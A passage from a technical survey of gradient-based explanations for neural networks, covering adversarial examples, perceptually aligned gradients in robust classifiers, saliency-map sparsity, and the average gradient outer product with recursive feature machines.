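In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness, and they acknowledge that they have no method for changing superposition directly. They measured superposition indirectly with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. These rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. However, a network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so reduced superposition could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. They also found that adversarial examples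 from a search with many steps activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unaltered pictures did. This is a correlation, so interference could cause the wrong answer or merely accompany it.

### What the accounts imply for transfer and gradients

If adversarial examples exploit useful features, they should transfer between networks that learn the same features. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, all the networks reached more than 95% accuracy by adding up the same evidence, but only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent. For attacks to transfer, the networks had to arrange the features similarly as well as learn them. Superposition could also explain why Li and colleagues found poor transfer between networks trained with different methods, if those methods lead to different arrangements. Perturbations that exploit one network's peculiarities,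 like Nakkiran's, should not transfer whether useful features or superposition explains transfer.

The accounts also differ on what a large derivative means. For Ilyas and colleagues, it can mark a faint pattern that helps to predict the label, and a network that ignored the pattern would lose accuracy. In the four-class example, the difference between the first two logits is x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄, so its gradient is (1, −1, −1, 1). The derivatives for x₃ and x₄ are as large as the other two, although neither number helps to decide between classes 1 and 2. A network with a wider hidden layer could leave them out of this comparison and make fewer mistakes. In Nakkiran's black and white images, the large derivatives come from fitting wrong labels. The gradient measures sensitivity correctly in all three cases, but a large derivative marks a useful pattern in the image only in the first.

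A single perturbation can also combine real evidence with interference. In the four-class example, the perturbation lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which is real evidence for class 2, but it also raises x₃, which is interference. A new network could learn from the real evidence, so superposition is compatible with the random-target result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from adversarial examples because the examples contain interfering combinations of useful computations. The next-class result is harder to explain this way, because the visible evidence for the original class is much stronger than the real evidence in the perturbation, and a network that learned from it would learn the wrong rule.

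## Comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The gradient map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise. When researchers train a network of the same design to withstand small perturbations, its map often shows the outline of the object. They need to know why the gradients change before they can treat the clearer map as a better explanation, or as a cleaner view of what the ordinary network does.

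### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every training image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r in Δ of loss(x + r, y; θ) ],

where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an l-infinity norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximum is hard to find exactly, so the training program approximates it. It takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside Δ if necessary, and repeats this several times. It then updates the weights on the altered images and goes on to the next batch.

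For a linear classifier with score w·x, the worst l-infinity perturbation of size ε lowers the correct answer's lead by ε‖w‖₁, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. Because w is also the input gradient, adversarial training favours a gradient with a small l1 norm, even though its objective has no explicit gradient term. With an l2 limit on the perturbation, it favours a small l2 norm instead.

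### Gradients that resemble the object

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They only rescaled and clipped the gradient values for display. The gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. They then changed images along the loss gradient by much more than the perturbations used in training. This produced a noisy copy of the original picture with an ordinary network, but often an image that looked like a member of another class with a robust one.

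They reason that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that also ignores them should be closer to human vision. They judged the pictures by eye and describe the experiments as exploratory. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes that such claims about robust networks rest mostly on visualisations and would need a rigorous definition of alignment with human perception.

An earlier method had produced similar pictures by penalising the gradient directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

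loss + λ‖∇loss‖₂²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced this objective in 1992 as "double backpropagation", because updating the weights requires differentiating a derivative. It slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. On digits, house numbers and letters, the penalised networks had smoother gradients that made more intuitive sense. They resisted adversarial examples made for other networks well, but seemed vulnerable to examples made specifically for them.

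In the same comparison, adversarial training made the gradients only slightly clearer. The later result probably differs because Tsipras and colleagues used several gradient steps to perturb the training images, while Ross and Doshi-Velez used one. Networks trained to resist one step can still fail when an attacker takes many.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label adversarial digits. For the penalised network, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On house numbers the difference was small (46.3% compared with 40.0%). The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

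### Robustness without adversarial training

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) tested a different way of making a classifier robust. *Randomized smoothing* averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, so that the predicted class provably stays the same within some l2 distance. Kaur and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained on noisy photographs, smoothed it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and changed photographs to raise the score of a chosen class. They allowed changes with an l2 length of 40, or about 26 brightness steps per pixel value on average. The changed photographs resembled the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. One made for "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes. As smoothing increased, the results tended to change from scattered parts to one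 coherent object.

They call this property *perceptually aligned gradients*. Other researchers also use the term for a single gradient map that shows visible features. This is a weaker property, because a map can show an object's outline without showing how to change the object into another one.

Clear gradients therefore do not require adversarial training. But Kaur and colleagues averaged the logit gradients over 20 noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad does with an ordinary network. Unlike an ordinary network, a smoothed classifier also makes its predictions by averaging over noisy copies, so the averaged gradient describes the function it uses to classify.

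### Alignment and distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced visual judgement with a number. For a classifier whose answer is the sign of a score S, they define the *alignment* of an image with its gradient as

α(x) = |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖₂.

The alignment is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image, and it then equals the image's length as a vector. For a linear score w·x, the alignment equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. For the image (3, 4), both are 3 with weights (1, 0) and 5 with weights (3, 4), where the gradient is a copy of the image. Moving the boundary further away therefore makes the gradient look more like the image.

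Adding a constant to the score breaks the equality between alignment and distance. If the score is w·x − 2 with weights (1, 0), the alignment is still 3, but the distance falls to 1. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the image doubles every logit, and each logit S equals x·∇S. If the network is also linear all the way to the nearest boundary, the distance again equals the alignment, when the alignment is computed from the difference between the logits of the two competing classes. Real networks have biases and are not linear all the way to the boundary, so for them Etmann and colleagues could prove only upper limits on an estimated distance, and these limits include extra terms that may be large.

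They trained networks of varying robustness with the gradient penalty. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, but rose and then levelled off on handwritten digits. Within a single digit network, images further from the boundary also had higher alignment, but an ImageNet network showed no visible correlation between the two. For photographs, alignment therefore helps to compare the robustness of different networks, but a clear map for one photograph does not indicate that the network's answer to it is especially stable.

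Alignment is also a poor measure of how good an explanation is, because a gradient that copied the whole photograph, including the background, would have the highest possible alignment. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating the two, and point out that alignment changes with the colour space and with shifts in pixel values.

### Sensitivity along the data and away from it

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that clear gradients come from low sensitivity in off-data directions. Their first theorem connects the two precisely. Split the gradient at an image into a part along the directions in which the data vary and a part perpendicular to them. For very small Gaussian noise,

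The fraction of the squared norm of the gradient ∇f that comes from its off-data part equals the mean squared output change from the noise's off-data part divided by the mean squared output change from all the noise.

For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the data vary only along the first input, both ratios are 16/25. This equality follows from the first-order approximation, so it holds for any differentiable function. It does not explain why robust training should lower the ratio.

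They argue, but do not prove, that training with the gradient penalty should remove off-data sensitivity first. The parts of the gradient along and off the data are perpendicular, so the penalty splits into a penalty on each. Shrinking the part along the data interferes with telling the classes apart, whereas shrinking the off-data part does not reduce accuracy on real images. This fits Melamed and colleagues' finding that ordinary training can leave random starting weights unchanged in off-data directions.

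Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at different strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions in which the images vary, then measured how much the outputs changed under noise along those directions and perpendicular to them. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell while sensitivity to noise along the data stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the data also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

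The clarity of the gradients was measured by their similarity to the output of a diffusion model, a generative network that estimates which changes would make a noisy image more typical of real ones. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level and then declined, so more robustness does not always give clearer gradients. The clearest gradients came from networks that were insensitive to changes that move an image away from the data distribution but were still accurate.

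They further suggest that clear gradients highlight only the *signal*, the part of the image that is informative about the label, and not the *distractor*, the part that is statistically independent of it. The comparison with a diffusion model cannot test this, because the model represents the background as well as the object. They tested it in a separate experiment by adding a letter "A" to images of digits as a distractor, and found that a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was.

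Their supporting theorem is that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely on the signal. Suppressors are an exception, because they would count as distractors but the best classifier is sensitive to them. The theorem therefore seems to need the further condition that the distractor remains uninformative once the signal is known. Srinivas and colleagues also note that some tasks have no distractor, in which case even an ideal gradient could highlight the whole image.

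### Does the link run the other way?

If robust training produces clear gradients, training for clear gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They minimised

loss + λ Σ_t [1 − cos(∇S_t(x), g(x, t))],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the logit gradient of class t and a target direction g(x, t). Because only the angle counts, the added term does not directly reward small gradients.

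They tried several target directions. The simplest points from the current image towards one arbitrary training image of class t. The most elaborate uses a diffusion model and the identity

∇log p(t | x) = ∇log p(x | t) − ∇log p(x),

which subtracts the changes that make an image more typical in general from those that make it more typical of class t. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, unaltered and under strong attacks.

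| Training | Unaltered | l2 up to 0.5 | l-infinity up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the diffusion model's directions | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Changing the gradients at the training images therefore made the networks considerably more robust. The effect grew with λ. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy under l2 attacks, compared with 46.04% for adversarial training.

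Whether resemblance to human perception improves robustness is less clear. Training towards one arbitrary picture per class gave most of the l2 robustness, even though such a picture is a crude guide to how a person would edit a photograph. Perhaps any smooth, consistent target would produce much of the robustness by preventing the gradient from changing erratically. Training towards equally smooth but meaningless patterns would distinguish between the two explanations.

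Clear gradients also do not guarantee robustness in general. Anders and colleagues showed that a network can be changed to make its maps display almost any picture while its outputs on the data stay the same. A neuron that switches on just beyond a training image does not affect the gradient at that image. The results of Ganz and colleagues apply to the networks that training tends to find, not to every network with clear gradients.

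### Why the maps become sparse

Adversarially trained networks often have maps in which a few pixels stand out and the rest are nearly dark. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offered a theoretical explanation for networks with one hidden layer. They study the objective

average loss + ε V + λ W,

where W is the weight decay penalty. V is the average, over the training examples, of the furthest that a perturbation of size ε can push the output towards the wrong label, divided by ε. As ε shrinks, V approaches the average size of the gradient. For l-infinity perturbations the relevant size is the l1 norm, as in the linear case.

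The theorem lets the number of examples n and the number of neurons m grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at matching rates, for instance m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). Networks that minimise the objective then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a function f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all functions with that loss, f has the smallest value of

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f],

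where α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] is the smallest weight decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could represent f.

An l1 penalty tends to produce sparse gradients because moving weight from a strong input to a weak one, while keeping the output the same, increases the l1 norm. Suppose a second input v is always half of u, and the network must output u. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) on u and v both do this. The first solution has the smaller l1 norm (1 versus 1.2), so an l1 penalty leads to the sparse solution, while the second has the smaller l2 norm (0.89 versus 1), so an l2 penalty leads the network to use both inputs.

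The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.
- The data have continuous densities and can fall anywhere in a bounded region. Photographs, by contrast, hardly vary in many directions.
- Some function in the limiting class attains the lowest expected loss.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the objective, or comes very close to it.

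The objective is also a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses, not including cross-entropy. The theorem describes a choice among functions that tie for the lowest loss, but with cross-entropy and data that can fall anywhere, only one function has the lowest loss. The gradient term therefore does not affect which function is chosen in the limit. Other losses, such as the absolute error, can allow ties at inputs where both labels are equally likely.

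The penalty still has an effect at the positive values of ε used in practice. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane whose labels are assigned by coin flip inside a central square. Ordinary cross-entropy training produced a very winding boundary through the square. Training against l-infinity perturbations produced a simple boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient involves only one input. With l2 perturbations, the boundary was simple but roughly diagonal.

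They then measured deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, a larger l-infinity budget during training lowered the average l1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold. That share would also rise if every derivative shrank equally, so they added *Hoyer sparsity*, which does not depend on scale:

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

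where g is the gradient and d its number of entries. It is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same magnitude. It too rose with the l-infinity budget. Training against l2 perturbations lowered the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, but Hoyer sparsity hardly changed and even fell at larger budgets, and weight decay alone had little effect. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the theory predicts sparsity for l-infinity perturbations but not for l2 ones.

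A gradient's sparsity is also distinct from its resemblance to the object. Srinivas and colleagues found clearer gradients after l2 adversarial training too, so the l1 penalty cannot explain why a gradient looks like a bird. "Sparse" here means that most derivatives are close to zero, though very few are exactly zero.

### Sparser maps that are not always steadier

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured several properties of plain gradient maps before and after l-infinity adversarial training. Each cell in the table gives the value for the ordinary network first, then the value for the adversarially trained one. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

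| Measure | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 89.9%, 79.9% | 90.9%, 80.5% | 96.3%, 70.8% |
| Sparsity (Gini index, higher is sparser) | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03, 13.12 | 2.33, 2.55 | 2.74, 2.88 |
| ROAD deletion score (higher is better) | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.13 |

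After adversarial training, the maps were sparser and changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image. However, relative output stability got worse. This measure is the change in the map relative to the change in the logits, so a higher value means less stability. Part of the increase may occur because adversarial training makes the logits steadier, which raises the value even when the map changes by the same amount.

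Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by adding an early layer that blurs the network's activations. On Fashion MNIST, this lowered the score from 13.12 to 11.77 and left the maps nearly as sparse.

They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with the blurring layer. Participants often called the adversarially trained maps "sharper but incomplete". Deletion scores, which test whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, hardly differed between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so there was no clear evidence that the maps people found more convincing were better at identifying the pixels that mattered.

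### Does a clear map name the pixels the network uses?

There is some evidence that gradients from adversarially trained networks are better guides to informative pixels. Besides the experiment with the letter "A", Shah and colleagues found positive DiffROAR scores for these networks on all four of their image collections. But a map's clarity or sparsity alone does not show that it is right.

Lunk and colleagues computed a robust network's gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The photograph contained neither object, yet these maps were also sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's. A sparse, structured map is therefore not evidence that the network has detected the class it was computed for.

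Dark pixels are just as easy to misread. A function's average gradient is smallest when the function changes where data are rare and stays flat elsewhere. Lunk and colleagues expect their penalty to favour gradients that are zero at many data points and sparse near the decision boundary. Some pixels in a sparse map may therefore be dark because of saturation rather than because the network ignores them.

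### Can a robust network's map explain an ordinary one?

A robust network's gradient describes that network, so someone who can deploy the robust network also gets a clearer map, though the network is usually less accurate. That map may not explain an ordinary network, because the two compute different functions. Ross and Doshi-Velez inferred from the changed decision boundaries that their penalised networks make predictions for "qualitatively different" reasons. Robust networks' maps did well in Srinivas and Fleuret's deletion test when applied to ordinary networks, but probably because they located the object.

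Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical example shows how badly the substitution can fail. The label y is 1 or −1. The first input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further inputs is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each of these inputs is almost useless alone, but their average has mean 0.04y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that takes the sign of this average makes about three mistakes in 100,000.

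An attacker who may change each input by 0.08 can shift the average to around −0.04y, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with more than 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. An adversarially trained linear classifier has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, the same as a classifier that uses only the first input.

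The ordinary classifier's gradient is zero for the first input and spread evenly over 10,000 others. A classifier that uses only the first input has the sparsest possible gradient. On 95% of examples, the two classifiers almost always give the same answer, but the sparse gradient would highlight the only input that the ordinary classifier ignores.

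## Gradients averaged over many inputs

Combining the gradients from a whole dataset is one way to avoid the instability of single gradients. SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over noisy copies of a single input. An average over a dataset can show the directions in input space along which the network's output generally varies, though it cannot explain the answer to any one input. The best evidence that gradients reflect what a network has learned comes from averages over datasets.

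### Multiplying before averaging

The *average gradient outer product* of a function f over n inputs is

M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

The gradient ∇f is a column of d derivatives, so ∇f∇fᵀ is a d-by-d matrix containing the product of every pair. M is the average of this matrix over the inputs. Each diagonal entry of M is the mean squared derivative with respect to one input value, and the other entries show whether two derivatives tend to have the same sign. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the mean squared slope of f along v. The mean squared slope is largest along the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue.

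Suppose f depends on its input only through one weighted sum, so that f(x) = g(u·x), where u has length 1. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = g′(u·x) u,

so every gradient is a multiple of u, and M is uuᵀ multiplied by the mean of g′². The only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is u itself.

Averaging the gradients instead of their outer products can lose this direction. For example, if g(t) = t² and u = (0.6, 0.8), two inputs with u·x = 1 and u·x = −1 have gradients (1.2, 1.6) and (−1.2, −1.6), which average to zero. Their outer products are identical because the minus signs cancel, so the average outer product has diagonal entries of 1.44 and 2.56 and off-diagonal entries of 1.92. Its eigenvalues are 4 along u and 0 along the perpendicular direction.

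A single non-zero gradient would have been enough to find u here. Averaging is needed when the function depends on several directions. For example, the gradient of x₁x₂ is (0, 1) at the input (1, 0) and (1, 0) at the input (0, 1). Neither gradient on its own shows that the function depends on both values, but the average of the outer products does.

Statisticians used such averages long before they were applied to neural networks. Härdle and Stoker wrote about average derivatives in 1989, and later work turned to the *expected gradient outer product*, which is the outer product of the gradient with itself, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. Engineers who study dynamical systems look for "active subspaces" in a similar way. *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations* (2018), a dissertation, proves that a simple estimate from data converges to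 the expected gradient outer product. Using this matrix to measure the distance between examples improved predictions based on nearby examples on several datasets. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020) extends the idea to problems with several classes.

The statisticians were studying an unknown function that generated their data, so they had to estimate its slopes. A trained network is a known function, so backpropagation gives its slopes exactly. But M then describes the network, which may differ from whatever produced the labels.

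### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin proposed that networks learn features by amplifying the directions that most affect their output. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), they state this as

WᵀW ∝ M,

where W is the weight matrix of a layer and M is the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's inputs. They call it the *deep neural feature ansatz*, an ansatz being an educated guess about the form of an answer. A diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights on one input. Rotating the layer's neurons does not change WᵀW, so it describes which inputs the layer amplifies and not what any single neuron represents.

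Some agreement between the two matrices is automatic. If f(x) = g(Wx), then ∇f = Wᵀ∇g and

M = WᵀKW,

where K is the average outer product of the gradients of g. Any direction that W maps to zero therefore has no slope in M either. The ansatz makes a further claim about the relative sizes of the remaining directions, and this could be false.

The researchers trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between WᵀW and M. To reduce the influence of the random starting weights, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's initial weights from its final ones. For networks that classified faces by features such as smiling or rosy cheeks, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

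A convolutional network applies the same weights to every small patch of a picture, so *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) averaged gradients over patches as well as pictures. Correlations were above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and lower before training. The resulting matrices for early layers act much like edge detectors. They show which local patterns the network amplifies, but not where in a picture it amplifies them.

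*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (*Science*, 2024) extends the evidence to recurrent networks and transformer language models. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) reports high correlations in all layers of practical models, including vision transformers and GPT-family models.

A high correlation alone is weak evidence of learning. One theorem in the 2022 paper shows that M and WᵀW are exactly proportional for a ReLU network whose later layers are random and infinitely wide, given normally distributed inputs and an average over the random output weights. This holds for any first layer, including one that has learned nothing. Better evidence is that WᵀW changes during training and M matches the changed matrix.

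### Testing the directions

For faces, which occupy roughly the same place in every picture, the diagonal of M forms a single map for the whole dataset. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it on a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, and found large values around the eyes. Giving every test picture the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region marked by the map lowered it by 27.22. Replacing a larger region would also lower accuracy more, so the comparison would be more convincing with regions of equal size. Still, averaged sensitivity successfully predicted that the eye region would contribute to lipstick detection, which is surprising. The network was probably using eye make-up or some other property that tends to accompany lipstick.

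They also tested for label information by retraining. They ranked the values in each face picture by the diagonal of the first layer's WᵀW, kept the top 2% (553 of 27,648), and trained new networks on those alone. Accuracy consistently rose. The same values are missing from every picture, so the pattern of missing values cannot reveal the label, as it can in the remove-and-retrain tests.

### Recursive feature machines

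If the average identifies useful directions, it should also help a method that cannot learn features by itself. Kernel machines are such a method. They predict from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, and someone fixes the measure of similarity in advance. A *recursive feature machine* instead adjusts it repeatedly:

1. Start with M as the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.
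2. Fit a kernel machine in which the similarity of x and z is exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where γ is a positive constant and ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
3. Replace M with the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor, and return to step 2.

If M becomes uuᵀ, two inputs that differ only in directions perpendicular to u count as identical.

On the 121 tabular tasks, the kernel with feature learning averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without feature learning, 81.96% for random forests and 79.37% for neural networks. Feature learning added less than two percentage points on average, but the gain can be much larger. In one test, pictures of planes and trucks had a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. Repeating the procedure raised test accuracy on these pictures from 55.8% to 100%, while training accuracy was 100% throughout.

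These experiments change the directions that the predictor uses and measure the result, so they give causal evidence that the average can find useful directions. They don't establish that neural networks learn by the same mechanism.

### Finding the directions before predicting well

It seems that a predictor would have to be accurate before its gradients could reveal what the labels depend on. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that this is not always so. They consider labels generated by a polynomial

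f*(x) = h(Ux) + noise,

where the rows of U are a few unknown directions among d input values. If f* has degree 4, an ordinary kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples to predict accurately. But if the linear part of f* already involves every relevant direction, slightly more than d examples are enough for the top eigenvectors of M to recover those directions. With d = 100 and constants ignored, that could be 1,000 examples instead of 100 million.

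One of their test functions is

h(z) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

For normally distributed z, the two parts have equal variance. A predictor that learns only the linear part misses half the variation, yet its gradient points in the right direction. In the experiments, the angle between the estimated and true directions became small while the test error was still fairly large. Further rounds of the recursive feature machine then reduced the error. This can work because the first update stretches the inputs along the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

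The proof requires inputs whose values are independently 1 or −1, a fixed number of relevant directions, and directions that do not concentrate too heavily on single inputs. Photographs meet none of these conditions exactly. The function's linear part must also involve all the relevant directions. The function x₁x₂ has no linear part, so the theorem requires more than d² examples for it.

### Where the ansatz fails

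The simple proportionality fails even for linear networks with two layers. Suppose the network's slope is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and training divides each slope evenly between the layers. The first layer then has weights 3 and 1, so WᵀW has entries 9 and 1, while M has entries 81 and 1. WᵀW is therefore the square root of M. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with L linear layers the right power is 1/L if the layers start out balanced. With weight decay, the relation also emerges eventually when the layers start out unbalanced. For some nonlinear networks, they give counterexamples that fit the training data arbitrarily well.

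Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed a case in which the two matrices are almost unrelated. The correct output is

0.02 x₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

and all but one in 100,000 examples, on average, are the input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), since the derivative for x₃ is x₄, which is zero. M is therefore concentrated on the first two inputs. But the rare examples force the network to learn x₃x₄ as well, and its coefficient is fifty times as large, so most of the weight goes to the last two inputs. The cosine similarity between M and WᵀW was below 0.068.

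In this example, M correctly shows that the output varies mainly with x₁ and x₂ over this dataset. But the weights also reflect how the network would respond to inputs it rarely receives, so an average over typical data can miss a strong sensitivity that appears only on unusual inputs.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive an alternative from the fact that the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero once training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ,

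WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_i (∇_h loss_i) h_iᵀ,

where h_i is the layer's input for example i. This relation needs no adjustable power, and its cosine similarity with WᵀW in the example was 0.994. It matched trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10 better than the ansatz did at convergence, but poorly for most of training.

They then used this matrix in place of M in a recursive feature machine. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.22%, compared with 85.10% for the original version and 83.71% without feature learning. The success of recursive feature machines is therefore weak evidence that the average gradient outer product is *the* mechanism of feature learning, since another matrix works just as well.

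### What averaging leaves unsettled

In UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, Beaglehole said that with their formula "one can simply interpret which features the network is using to make predictions". This is fair if "using" means being sensitive to a direction on average over a dataset, but it does not extend to the reason for a single prediction. In the earlier task with ten numbers, where the signal appears in one of the first five, averaging the simple sum's gradients over the dataset gives all five equal weight, which is correct for the dataset even though it was leakage for a single input.

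Katakam tries to combine the two by multiplying the gradient for one picture by weights computed from the diagonal of M. The weights are meant to suppress isolated spikes in favour of pixels that matter consistently, but they would also darken a pixel that rarely matters, even in a picture where it determines the answer.

Averaging removes only what differs between inputs. The bank's altered loan score has the same gradient for every applicant, so gender looks just as irrelevant after averaging. A term added to every logit also remains if M uses the gradient of a single logit. Averaging also doesn't solve the suppressor problem. The perfect classifier a − b has the gradient (1, −1) at every example, so M has equally large diagonal entries for a and the uninformative b.

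Squaring also prevents noise from cancelling. A signed average over many inputs would nearly remove the fine wave added to the loss in an earlier example, but the wave adds about 5,000 to every entry of the average outer product.

A direction can also be missing from M even though it determines the answer. Suppose the output is 10u, cut off at −1 and 1, and every example has u = 1 or u = −1. The function is flat at every example, so M is zero, although u alone separates the classes. M measures only how the function varies very close to the examples, so it misses changes between groups of examples.

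Finally, the formula for M contains no labels. They affect it only through training, so a network that has memorised random labels has an average gradient outer product too. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, study a procedure that uses the labels directly. For the first layer, it computes

C = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ

and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms. In the example of the two coins, with heads as 1, tails as −1 and labels of 1 and −1, neither coin is correlated with the label, but the off-diagonal entry of C is −1. The matrix therefore reveals that the pair is informative before anyone has trained a network, though it cannot show whether a particular network uses the pair.
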